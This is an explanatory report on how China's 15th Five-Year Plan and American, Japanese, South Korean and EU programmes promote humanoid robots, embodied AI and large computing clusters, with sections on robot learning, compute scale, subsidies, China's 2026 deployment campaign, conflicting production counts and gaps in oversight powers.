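# State industrial plans for humanoid robots and large computing centres, and their effects on AI development and oversight

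## What are embodied AI, large compute and a state industrial plan?

Several governments are promoting robots that run on AI models and the very large computing centres where developers train the strongest of those models. China has included both in its 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are pursuing some of the same aims by other means.

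The two technologies are linked because the control software of a modern robot usually begins as a model trained on text and images in a computing centre. Otherwise they have little in common. A robot is a mass-produced machine that can injure bystanders, while a computing centre is a building full of chips that produces software. A government that promotes both therefore has to deal with machine safety law, which is old and detailed, and with the law on AI models, which is new and lacks detail.

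### Embodied AI and the human shape

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Companies also market it as "physical AI", and Chinese policy documents call it "embodied intelligence". A humanoid robot is a robot with a roughly human shape. In *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) distinguish the two with the example of a robot that sits at a reception desk and waves at visitors. It is humanoid but barely embodied AI, because it can wave by following a fixed routine. A self-driving car is not humanoid, but it is embodied AI because it senses the traffic, decides and steers in real time.

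Embodied AI has no sharp boundary. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe a spectrum and put the Walker S2, a factory humanoid from the Chinese firm UBTech that changes its own batteries, at the lower end. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the field where classical robots overlap with software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set new machines apart from old ones, which matters when a ministry counts its "embodied AI" companies.

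In teleoperation, a person controls the machine from a distance. The vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2021), classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", not a robot. Viewers cannot tell from a video whether a machine is teleoperated. According to *Embodied AI*, a study by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, the humanoids that dance and kickbox in company films seldom act autonomously. Either engineers have programmed the moves in advance or an operator is controlling the machine.

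### From the programmed arm to the learned robot

Most robots at work today are neither humanoid nor embodied AI. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, more than 600,000 of them new that year. MERICS reports that China built about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total but far fewer than the 556,000 industrial robots in the same comparison.

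IFR's *Industrial Robots* uses the ISO definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes. This is essentially an arm that can do a new task when someone writes a new program for it. Mobility Engineering's *How Physical AI Expands Industrial Robots’ Capabilities* (2026) describes the traditional method as defining the task precisely, programming the motion and repeating it with minimal variation. In a car plant, an engineer enters the weld points as coordinates. The controller moves the arm through them and continuously checks that each joint is in its programmed position. This feedback covers only the arm itself, so if a door panel is five centimetres too far to the left, the arm misses it unless the engineer has added a sensor for that case.

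With a learned robot, nobody writes the movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, express the robot's control rule, or policy, as

π(A_t | o_t), with o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t] and A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, …, a_{t+H−1}].

Here I_t stands for the camera images at time t, ℓ_t for the instruction in words ("put the cup on the shelf"), and q_t for the state of the robot's body, such as the angles of its joints. The model uses these to compute A_t, a short sequence of the next H movements. The motors carry them out, the cameras take new images, and the process repeats. If the cup has moved, the new images show it and the model can adjust the next movements.

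The policy is learned from examples. Typically an operator steers the robot through a task many times by teleoperation while the machine records images and movements. Training then adjusts the model until its output resembles what the operator did. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that such recordings are expensive and hard to scale. The internet has no supply of them comparable to its supply of text. The developers of π0, a well-known 2024 model, used about 10,000 hours of recordings. Training grounds, which are often publicly funded sites where robots practise tasks and record data, exist because of this scarcity.

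The main models in embodied AI are vision-language-action models, which take in images and an instruction and put out robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with a model called RT-2. It started with a vision-language model already trained on web data, expressed robot movements as pieces of text, and trained the model further on robot recordings and web data together. The robot could then use knowledge that no operator had demonstrated. Kawaharazuka and colleagues count only models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes those that merely pick from a set of ready-made skills. The largest version of RT-2 was slow, making only one to three decisions a second, so newer designs often pair a slow model with a fast one. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, the part that interprets the scene runs ten times a second and the part that moves the robot issues 120 movements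 a second. Humanoids commonly need a further controller for balance, because their legs, waist and arms all move at once.

Such models can fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training. Kadam and Parsa review two sets of experiments on LIBERO, a widely used simulated test. In one, two models that had scored above 90 percent fell to zero when the experimenters moved the objects slightly from their training positions. In the other, changing the camera angle or starting pose cut success from about 95 percent to under 30 percent. A later model did better, still succeeding 38 percent of the time on one group of tasks, and results in a factory may differ from those in simulation. Still, the finding matters for certification. An inspector can read the program of a conventional arm, but has to test a learned robot under many conditions and may miss failures that occur under others.

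### Compute, clusters and FLOP

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. (Chip makers use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which measures speed, and the two are easy to confuse.) For today's language models there is a handy rule of thumb:

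C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters, that is, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, in the training data. The six consists of about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second that achieves 40 percent of that in practice would need about 500 years. Ten thousand such chips working together without interruption would need 18 days.

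A computing cluster is a large number of AI chips linked so that they can work on one training run, and the difficult part is getting them to work together. Each chip, or group of chips, processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then combine their results over fast connections, update the model and start on the next portion of data, repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. One slow connection can hold up all the chips, so the connections matter almost as much as the chips themselves. Daily use requires less coordination because the parameters no longer change. Each copy of the model runs on one chip or a handful, and answers users' requests independently of the other copies. The same building can train a model for part of the year and serve customers later, so an outsider can't tell from its size alone what the operator is using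 it for.

Robots need far less computing power. Most recent vision-language-action models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and those whose developers name the hardware run on a single graphics processor or a cloud service. Kadam and Parsa also list SONIC, a controller for humanoid movement that took 21,000 processor hours to train, which a cluster of ten thousand comparable chips could complete in about two hours. MERICS notes that the chips in Nvidia's Jetson modules, which many Chinese humanoid makers use, cannot connect to other chips in the way that training in data centres requires. Even a large number of robots therefore cannot replace a cluster, but the robots' models still depend on one because their underlying vision-language models were trained there.

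The difference in scale matters legally because some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can exceed this threshold. A robot model with 3 billion parameters will very likely stay far below it, however much harm the robot could do.

### The tools of a state industrial plan

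A state industrial plan is a government programme that steers chosen industries through targets, money, purchases, land, standards or trade rules. Officials and firms learn from the targets what their superiors will count. Targets matter especially in China because lower-level plans have to follow the national one. In the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of New Five-Year Plan*, the federation's president says thousands of sectoral and regional plans must align with the national plan. One of China's aims is to double the density of robots in manufacturing by 2030.

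State money comes in several forms. A guidance fund is a state-backed investment fund that takes on part of the risk in the hope that private investors will follow, and its managers choose which firms to back. A subsidy covers part of a project's cost whether or not the project earns anything. MERICS reports that some Chinese provinces and cities pay up to 30 percent of the cost of automation projects or give discounts to buyers of humanoids. Buyers who get a discount choose which firm's robots to buy.

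State enterprises can buy humanoid robots before the machines pay for themselves, which gives manufacturers customers. By a calculation that MERICS cites, a humanoid becomes worthwhile for a Chinese factory at around 160,000 yuan, while the average machine costs 300,000 to 500,000. Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, a work plan template for provincial industry departments and central state enterprises, shows what an official request looks like. Its sample entry describes a battery factory where workers plug in test connectors that carry several hundred volts. A humanoid is to take over this task, with a success rate of at least 99 percent and no more than 15 seconds per attempt. Another column is for the number of robots to be deployed by November 2026, and the sample answer is ten.

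Governments can also supply what firms lack. Public training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate data for start-ups that could hardly afford to collect it alone, and the models then learn the tasks that the centres stage. For computing centres, land and power matter more. A large cluster can use as much electricity as a city. A government may help more by assigning a site, speeding up the permit or bringing forward the grid connection than by paying for chips, because a company can often buy chips faster than it can connect to the grid.

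The last policy tool is rules, which include standards and trade controls. Standards make parts fit together and let buyers compare products. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports the first national framework of this kind, released in February 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *Landmark Yardstick for Embodied AI Released* (2026) reports a first industry standard with common test methods, in effect since June. A voluntary standard gains force when a law or a public tender refers to it. Import and export rules determine who can buy components and where companies can sell their products. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to MERICS, those controls have so far not focused on the chips inside robots, but this may change.

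All these tools are announced long before they have any effect, so a reader has to separate what a plan says from what has been budgeted and what has been done. MERICS puts China's national venture capital guidance fund and its regional funds at one trillion yuan. That sum covers 20 years and other emerging technologies besides robotics, an average of 50 billion a year for all of them. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report a 15-year Beijing fund of 100 billion yuan and a first closing of 560 million for Shanghai's embodied AI fund. The Beijing figure is the size the city has announced. A closing is money that investors have committed but the fund has not yet spent.

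Output figures need the same care, because a government can meet a production target without getting much useful work from the robots. China exceeded its 2025 target of more than 10,000 humanoids, but many of them went to training centres and research laboratories. Even the founder of UBTech rates humanoids in Chinese factories as only half as efficient as people.

### Oversight as four powers

Oversight means that someone has the power to test, inspect, require reports on, correct or stop an AI system or its developer.

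The most familiar power is the power to test before release. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 provides for outside bodies to check machines against its safety rules. Perlo and colleagues, who reviewed American, British and EU rules as of 2025, doubt that this is enough for embodied AI, because existing consumer-safety laboratories examine things like materials and locking mechanisms and have no proper method for testing a robot that may move around private homes. For a frontier model, the equivalent is a test for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it to the public.

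The power to learn of incidents requires, at a minimum, that a record exists and that someone is obliged to hand it over. Perlo and colleagues found the record-keeping duty itself unclear, because the Machinery Regulation requires firms to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, whereas the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. Liability, the third power, determines who pays. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, which is responsible for the car while it drives itself. Care robots have no equivalent entity, so the maker, software supplier, owner and operator can all blame each other.

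Oversight also includes the power to stop a system. One form is the emergency button on a robot, which engineers have decades of experience with. A different form is an authority's power to halt a whole product line after an accident, or to interrupt a training run in a computing centre. Timing matters here too, because nobody can recall a model once strangers have copied it.

Technical standards can support these powers without conferring them. In an interview with 杨 (2026), an official of the committee for humanoid robot standards under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) said that its safety framework should make risks identifiable, constrain behaviour and make responsibility traceable. A related platform will give every humanoid an identity for its whole service life, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service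 Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026). That identity would be useful in investigating an accident, but only if someone is responsible for the investigation and the manufacturer has to answer their questions.

The battery factory's work plan has columns for the firms involved, the technical requirements and the number of robots due by November, but none for accidents. Other instructions to the same enterprises may well cover accidents. Any plan of this kind sets out who is to deploy how many machines by what date. The question is whether the plan, or anything attached to it, also sets out who may test the machines, who must be told of an accident, who pays for the damage and who can order the machines switched off.

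## What do the national plans promise, and with what tools?

Government plans for robots and computing power differ greatly in legal force. China's national legislature approves each five-year plan, and officials at every level have to follow it. The American AI Action Plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies. Japan, South Korea and the European Union work mostly through budgets, industry alliances and strategy papers.

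### China: from one ministry to the whole government

China's current plan traces back to guiding opinions on humanoid robots that MIIT adopted on 2 November 2023, with goals for 2025 and an outlook to 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots*. Xinhua's *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023) reports that MIIT wanted two or three humanoid makers with global influence by 2025, along with a number of smaller, specialised firms. The ministry wanted a secure supply chain by 2027. Dang, in the South China Morning Post, quotes a further goal, to "realise mass production by 2025". That goal is vague, because the roughly 12,800 humanoids that China built in 2025 count as mass production for a new industry but would be very few for a car maker.

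In March 2025 the Government Work Report, which the premier presents to the legislature every year, named embodied AI for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Gov’t Work Report Mentions ‘Embodied AI’, ‘6G’ for First Time* (2025). The premier listed it with biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, and promised a mechanism to increase funding for such industries, according to the government's website, gov.cn. The mention is a sign to every other ministry that embodied AI is no longer only MIIT's business, though it brings no money by itself.

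The State Council, China's cabinet, followed with its "AI+" opinions, dated 21 August 2025 and released five days later. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated them into English as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). In them, the State Council asks all provincial governments and ministries to speed up the use of AI in practically every industry. This time it set numerical goals. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives them as more than 70 percent adoption of new AI applications, such as intelligent terminals and agents, by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A phone with an AI assistant could presumably count, so China might reach 90 percent with very few humanoid robots.

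Ministries then write versions for their own sectors. In the energy version, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), the planning commission and the energy administration call for embodied AI to reach real-world use in key scenarios. Power companies therefore receive the general goal of "AI in every industry" as a request for particular machines in particular places.

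### The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026. On the same day, it passed a law on how such plans are made and whom they bind, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026).

The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, puts robots in two lists. Robotics as a whole is a "strategic emerging industry", along with new-energy vehicles and aerospace, and the government wants to scale these industries up. Embodied AI is an "industry of the future", along with nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. The tasks for this second group are more tentative: trying out different technical routes, finding business models that work and exploring rules for the market. The government evidently regards embodied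 AI as less mature than the robot industry, which is expected to sell it.

According to a box on new industries, the government will plan training environments for embodied AI "in a coordinated manner", combine virtual with physical training, and develop "large-brain/small-brain" models, which pair a slow model with a fast one. It will also "accelerate the upgrading and commercialization of humanoid robots and other physical form factor products". Humanoids are the only shape the drafters name, but the support is open to others. Elsewhere they propose embodied AI for sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work.

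Under the Plan, the government will speed up the development of national computing hubs, schedule computing power across the whole country, and encourage public bodies to buy or lease computing services. For "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters", the kind that matters most for frontier models, it promises only "feasibility studies". The Plan does not contain a decision to build such clusters. Construction before 2030 is still possible, because a later chapter allows major projects in the preparatory stage to go ahead once conditions are ripe.

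The Plan's table of main indicators has 20 entries, and the government marks each as binding or "anticipatory". By this count, eight are binding, and they cover years of schooling, carbon emissions, the share of non-fossil energy, fine dust, water quality, forests, grain and energy production. None of the 20 concerns robots or computing power. The International Federation of Robotics reports that China aims to double its robot density, but the table does not include that target. The nearest entries, both anticipatory, are growth in research spending of more than 7 percent a year and a rise in the core digital industries from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP.

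The tools are easier to find than the targets. They include publicly planned training sites, demonstration projects, special zones for future industries and arrangements for sharing investors' risk. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford University collection of expert comments on the Plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society adds bank credit. Large Chinese banks have begun to expand their lending to technology firms, and some aim for growth of around 30 percent. Outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025. That total covers all fields of technology, not only robotics, and firms have to repay the loans, so they are not subsidies.

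Regulation is another tool. In the same collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang notes that the Plan mentions sandbox regulation, which permits supervised tests before general rules exist, and trigger-based regulation, under which the authorities wait for a concrete risk before they step in. She argues that Chinese lawmakers use law to clear the way for new products as much as to restrain them. Her main example is the robotaxi, which by her count operates in more than 20 Chinese cities and six American ones. It is uncertain whether this approach will extend to humanoids, because the Plan lists intelligent driving, but not embodied AI, among the fields that are to get legislation.

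Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, is less impressed by the Plan because he finds it full of aspirations with few specifics. For example, it promises companies more data from state-funded research but does not specify who will choose the companies or how much each will get. It also provides for coordinated training sites for robots without specifying which firms may use them or on what terms.

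### Whom the Chinese plan binds

The new planning law partly settles whether the national plan is legally binding. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, presents the three drafts alongside the adopted text. Article 22 requires every region and department to draw up its own arrangements for carrying out the national plan. Under Article 26, their policies must conform to the plan's direction for industry. Article 27 requires them to allocate public resources accordingly, and central government money goes first to the plan's major tasks and projects.

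This constrains ministries, but only loosely where the Plan's wording is loose. A ministry that cut all support for embodied AI would be acting against the Plan, but one that backed wheeled robots instead of humanoids probably would not, since the text covers both. The Plan's chapter on implementation makes a similar distinction. The authorities are to divide up and assign responsibility for binding indicators and for tasks in areas such as public services and security, while for industrial development, which includes robots, they are to create favourable conditions.

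Provinces must also submit their draft plans to the central planning authority, which checks them against the national plan. Once the provincial congress has approved a plan, the province must file it with the same authority. Cities and counties must fit their plans to those of the level above, with some room for local conditions. China Policy's *National Development Planning Law* interprets the law as the latest step in a longer effort to take back discretion from ministries and local governments. The legislator Zhou Guangquan, one of the law's main advocates, hopes it will curb arbitrary local deviations, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions*.

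Other observers see planning in China becoming looser. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, notes that five-year plans have become less prescriptive since the reforms that began in 1979, and that broad priorities have replaced detailed growth figures. Triolo likewise describes the current plan as high-level guidance. The two views are compatible because the law tightens the procedure by which lower levels follow the plan, but the plan gives them few exact instructions on robots.

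Local governments set numerical targets of their own. Dongguan Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）* (2025) sets targets for Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province. By 2027 the city wants more than 1,000 companies in its intelligent robot cluster, combined revenue of more than 100 billion yuan, at least three industrial districts for robots and at least 50 model use cases. The figures cover industrial robots as well as newer types. The city adopted them in April 2025, eleven months before the national plan they are now supposed to follow, and cited a provincial plan as one of its grounds. The hard targets for Chinese robots may well be found in municipal documents.

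Under Article 4 of the law, the plan guides and regulates the conduct of "social actors", where the first draft had referred only to business entities. But the law sets no penalty for companies that ignore the plan. Its one article on liability applies to state personnel who abuse their power, neglect their duties or otherwise break the law in planning work. A private firm that ignores the plan still risks losing access to public funds, land, state customers and cheap credit, which may be enough to persuade it to comply. State enterprises have less choice because the state owns them, and the 2026 deployment campaign is aimed mainly at them.

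It is unclear how strictly the authorities will check the results. Superiors use plan implementation as an important reference when they judge a region or department, and the government must evaluate the plan halfway through and at the end. The Communist Party's central leadership must approve both evaluations before they go to the legislature. Before the law passed, Wei warned in *What to look out for at this year's meeting of China's legislature* (Czin and Pearson, 2026), a collection by several China scholars, that this step could remove candid analysis from the reports. If robots in model factories turn out to be of little use, legislators may not learn this from the official evaluation.

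### The United States: an AI plan without a robotics strategy

The closest American counterpart is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. Most of it deals with AI models, data centres and exports. In a short passage on manufacturing that mentions robots, the White House recommends public investment in new production technologies and asks the Commerce Department to meet with industry about supply chain problems in robot and drone manufacturing. The plan sets no target for the number of robots and no deadline. For computing, the White House wants faster permits, federal land for data centres and a stronger electricity grid, but it leaves the clusters to private companies.

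The document has limited legal force. It is a statement of policy from the president to his administration, and agencies can act on it as far as existing laws and budgets allow. Congress must approve any new money, and the document imposes no duties on companies. A later president can drop it at will, whereas under the Chinese law, amending the five-year plan requires the consent of the Party leadership and a vote of the legislature's standing committee.

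The federal government had no national robotics strategy when the Action Plan appeared, and it issued none during the rest of 2025. Those who have asked for one include the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, and contributors to the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington. The Association for Advancing Automation, the trade body of the North American robot industry, published its own proposal in March 2025, calling for a federal robotics office, tax incentives for companies that buy robots, training programmes and more money for research.

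The main argument for a strategy is coordination. In the United States, different agencies fund robotics research, buy robots, control trade and protect workers, but none is required to check whether American firms could still obtain motors, gears and magnets if Chinese suppliers stopped delivering. A robot maker has little reason to pay for a more expensive second source that its competitors would also use. A government could share that cost or act as the first large customer.

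One reason for caution is that a trade body asking for tax incentives represents its members' interests. Another is that a strategy with targets for humanoids would commit public money to a type of machine that is still much less efficient than a factory worker. A strategy limited to components, test sites and research would avoid most of this risk, because the results would be useful whatever shape successful robots take.

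### Japan, South Korea and the European Union

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) makes most of the country's robot policy. Its reported goal is about 10 million robots by 2040. This far more plausibly means all robots that run on AI, including arms, carts and service machines, than humanoids alone, since 10 million humanoids would be nearly 800 times as many as China built in 2025. Even the broader goal is about twice the number of industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025. The figure is therefore unsuitable for comparisons of humanoid production unless METI defines it as a count of humanoids.

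In December 2025, Japan's government presented a draft budget for fiscal year 2026 that contained 387.3 billion yen for domestic AI models, data infrastructure and physical AI together. How much of this goes to robots depends on later decisions by the ministry. For computing, the state likewise pays part of the cost, and companies build and run the facilities.

In April 2025 South Korea's industry ministry launched the K-Humanoid Alliance, a group of about 40 companies, universities and research institutes. The members are to develop a common AI model for robots by 2028, along with a light humanoid that can lift 20 kilograms, and the ministry wants the country to be among the leaders in humanoids by 2030. The alliance divides up work that several firms would otherwise do separately, with robot makers supplying the bodies, universities the model, and large manufacturers the factories for testing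 them. The ministry spoke of more than one trillion won by 2030, but that includes private investment.

In November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung presented the 2026 budget and announced a separate, larger sum of about six trillion won over five years for physical AI in industries such as robots, cars, ships and semiconductors. He also proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI overall in 2026. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. For computing, South Korea relies on buying foreign chips. Under an October 2025 agreement, Nvidia is to supply more than 260,000 processors, about 50,000 for public projects and the rest for companies.

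The European Union's plans for computing and robotics are spread across several papers. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 provides for up to five large computing centres, called "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission hopes to raise 20 billion euros for them from public and private sources. The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy. It treats robotics as one of several sectors and includes measures to connect developers with European companies that might use their machines. The Commission has announced about one billion euros for the whole strategy. In January 2025 it had also promised a separate plan for robotics.

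All of these EU papers are communications, which set out what the Commission intends to do and create no duties for member states or firms. The EU's binding rules are in regulations such as the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which concern safety far more than production. For robot makers, EU law therefore mainly sets the conditions for selling a robot, while industrial policy mainly offers grants they can apply for.

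### The plans side by side

| Country | Document and date | Robot goal | Compute goal | Main tool | Money announced or budgeted, not spent | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Faster commercialisation of humanoids and other embodied AI; no figure among the main indicators | National hubs; feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters | Planning duties for officials, state funds, purchases, training sites | Announced: one trillion yuan in venture funds over 20 years, for many technologies | On officials, in general terms; not on private firms |
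| United States | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None in numbers | Faster construction of private data centres | Permits, federal land, deregulation | No separate sum for robots | No |
| Japan | METI goal for 2040; draft budget, December 2025 | About 10 million robots by 2040 (reported; probably all AI robots) | Support for domestic capacity | Subsidies to companies | Draft budget: 387.3 billion yen for AI models, data and physical AI | No |
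| South Korea | K-Humanoid Alliance, April 2025; budget speech, November 2025 | Common robot model by 2028; among the leaders by 2030 | More than 260,000 Nvidia chips, public and private | Industry alliance, research money | Announced: six trillion won over five years for physical AI | No |
| European Union | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025; Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Wider use of robots; no number | Up to five gigafactories | Grants, joint investment | Announced: 20 billion euros for gigafactories, partly private; about one billion for Apply AI | No |

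The sums are not directly comparable. The Chinese sum covers 20 years and the Japanese sum a single year, while the European figure for gigafactories includes private money that investors have not yet promised. The United States would rank last by these sums, even though its companies operate many of the largest clusters, because the state does not pay for them.

The plans are more alike in their language than in their budgets. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, also writing for DigiChina, finds that the Chinese and American plans both put AI at the centre of strategic competition. The White House wants "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The Chinese drafters write of winning the "strategic initiative" and describe research with military imagery. Both governments want to develop and spread AI faster, and both favour open-source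 models despite the safety risks. The Chinese plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan.

Chorzempa sees the role of the state as the greatest difference between the plans. The American government tries to remove what it regards as obstacles for companies, while the Chinese government itself organises the supply of chips, computing power and data. South Korea, with its alliance and its public share of the chips, works more like China than its political system might suggest, and Japan and the EU fall between the United States and China. A robot maker in Dongguan has to convince a city government that has a quota of use cases to fill by 2027, while one in the United States usually has to convince a private investor or a customer who expects the robot to pay for itself.

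## How do state programmes change which robots get built and used?

A Chinese robot maker can receive public money at almost every stage of its business. A city pays part of its research costs, a public training ground takes some of its first robots, and a state enterprise gives it access to a workplace and places an order. The data the robots record as they work improve the models, and better models should in time attract customers who buy without public help. Most of the dispute over these programmes is about whether those customers will appear.

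### From a national priority to a local subsidy

The Five-Year Plan favours humanoids without giving numbers, so cities and districts decide what to pay for. Under the Minhang District Economic Commission's *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施* (2026), this district of Shanghai pays up to 30 percent of what a firm spends on developing core components such as motors, sensors and robot chips, capped at 30 million yuan. It also pays up to 30 percent of the cost of computing power, capped at 5 million yuan a year, and supports companies that buy new embodied AI products and adapt them for use. The district reduces the risk of waste by requiring that subsidised components have reached the market and that buyers of subsidised robots not be affiliated with the developer, so a company can't collect the money by selling to itself.

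Training grounds are the next stage. In *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under MIIT, and two partners counted more than 70 in operation at the end of June 2026 and 46 under construction or planned. Local governments in 18 provinces had issued over 40 policy documents supporting them. The largest, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, uses hundreds of humanoids. Operators teleoperate the robots to fold clothes, scan parcels and turn keys in locks. A state-owned group holds 67 percent of the operating company and the robot maker Leju holds the rest, according to The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* (2026). The planned investment is 700 million yuan, of which 200 million has been spent on the first three phases.

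Shared training bases can save small firms a lot of money. In Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026), the founder of a Hangzhou robot company says that training data for a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan, and that his firm now finds everything it needs at a shared base. As a user of the base, he has reason to praise it, but the saving is plausible because many firms can share its rooms, operators and equipment.

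CAICT notes that AgiBot, a large Shanghai robot maker, and others began building sites to collect robot training data on their own initiative in 2024, and that American firms such as Apptronik and Tutor Intelligence run similar sites. Without public support, China would probably still have these sites, but there would be fewer of them, and most would belong to companies that keep the data for themselves.

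### The deployment campaign of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 MIIT and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which supervises the large enterprises owned by the central government, published a joint notice on putting robots to work. MIIT's news account, 工信微报, carries the full text in *工信部、国资委启动2026年度人形机器人与具身智能实景实训专项行动* (2026). The notice covers ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, and the central enterprises. Each province must select at least 20 real workplaces and each enterprise at least ten. The notice set deadlines of 30 June for submitting plans and 30 November for reporting results.

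For each workplace, the user forms a consortium with a robot maker and suppliers of models and parts. The user opens the site, sets measurable goals and supplies data on how the job is done. The maker trains the robot there. The user, or an outside body it hires, then writes the test rules, measures success rate, speed, safety and cost, and issues a report. If the robot passes, the province or enterprise is supposed to deploy it at similar sites. Buyers who hesitate over the price can lease a robot or pay for the work it does.

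This sequence sensibly puts testing before mass purchase, but a state enterprise with a quota to fill may also write the test its robots must pass. The ministries promise favourable treatment in later policies and projects to regions and companies that do well, which gives those regions and companies another reason to report success. The notice does provide for exit channels where the technology or the workplace changes quickly, so an enterprise can withdraw a robot that disappoints.

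The ministries set two goals for the end of 2026: more than 100 "high-value" uses, and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000 units. News reports often overstate the second goal. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes it as 10,000 humanoids in commercial use. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* (2026) stays closer to the Chinese wording with "ten-thousand-unit-scale deployment capacity". Makers, suppliers and service firms could have the capacity to install 10,000 robots while only a fraction of them are at work. The campaign also covers four-legged robots, so even if 10,000 were deployed, they would not all have to be humanoids.

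The first goal is easier to meet than it looks. Ten provinces with 20 workplaces each would supply 200, and each state enterprise would add ten more, although not every workplace will yield a high-value use. On 19 October MIIT announced that testing and deployment were under way in more than 300 settings, according to IT之家's *今年上半年我国人形机器人产量超 4 万台，预计全年将突破 10 万台*. That is roughly what the quotas would produce if everyone complied, so it is better evidence of compliance than of useful work. MIIT did not say how many robots were in service. If each of the 300 settings used ten, as in the sample work plan's battery factory, the total would be 3,000.

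The reports due on 30 November go to the two ministries, which are to assess the campaign as a whole and publicise outstanding results. The notice does not commit them to publishing the failures, which would be the most useful part for other companies, since a factory manager learns more from a robot that broke down after three weeks than from another prize-winning case.

The campaign changes what makers work on. In *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026), Shao Hao, who directs a robotics laboratory at the phone maker Vivo, says its purpose is to move the industry from demonstrations to tasks. The campaign also gives makers more choice in the robot's body, because the Beijing Municipal Government's template for the work plans counts machines on wheels as humanoid robots. Factory floors are flat, and a two-armed robot on a wheeled base doesn't fall over as easily as one on legs. Makers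 who want these orders may therefore do better to improve their robots' hands than their walking.

### How many robots, and who has them

For 2025, MERICS reports 12,800 humanoids, Xinhua reports 14,400 shipped, and Economic Information Daily's *两部门启动实景实训行动* (2026) gives about 17,000. The gap between counts widened in 2026. MIIT puts production in the first half of the year at over 40,000 and expects more than 100,000 for the whole year. An industry report in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) also gives a figure of over 40,000, but for shipments. The market research firm IDC, however, counted just under 25,000 shipped worldwide in the same six months, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026), and The Business Times cites a figure of 19,100.

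Unsold stock could explain part of the difference between production and shipments, but not why one count of shipments is twice another. The most likely reason is that the counts use different definitions of "humanoid", for instance in whether they include small home robots or machines on wheels. All the counts for 2026 indicate very fast growth. China's share of world shipments was roughly 80 percent in 2025, based on figures from Xinhua, and about 97 percent in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Global Times and The Business Times.

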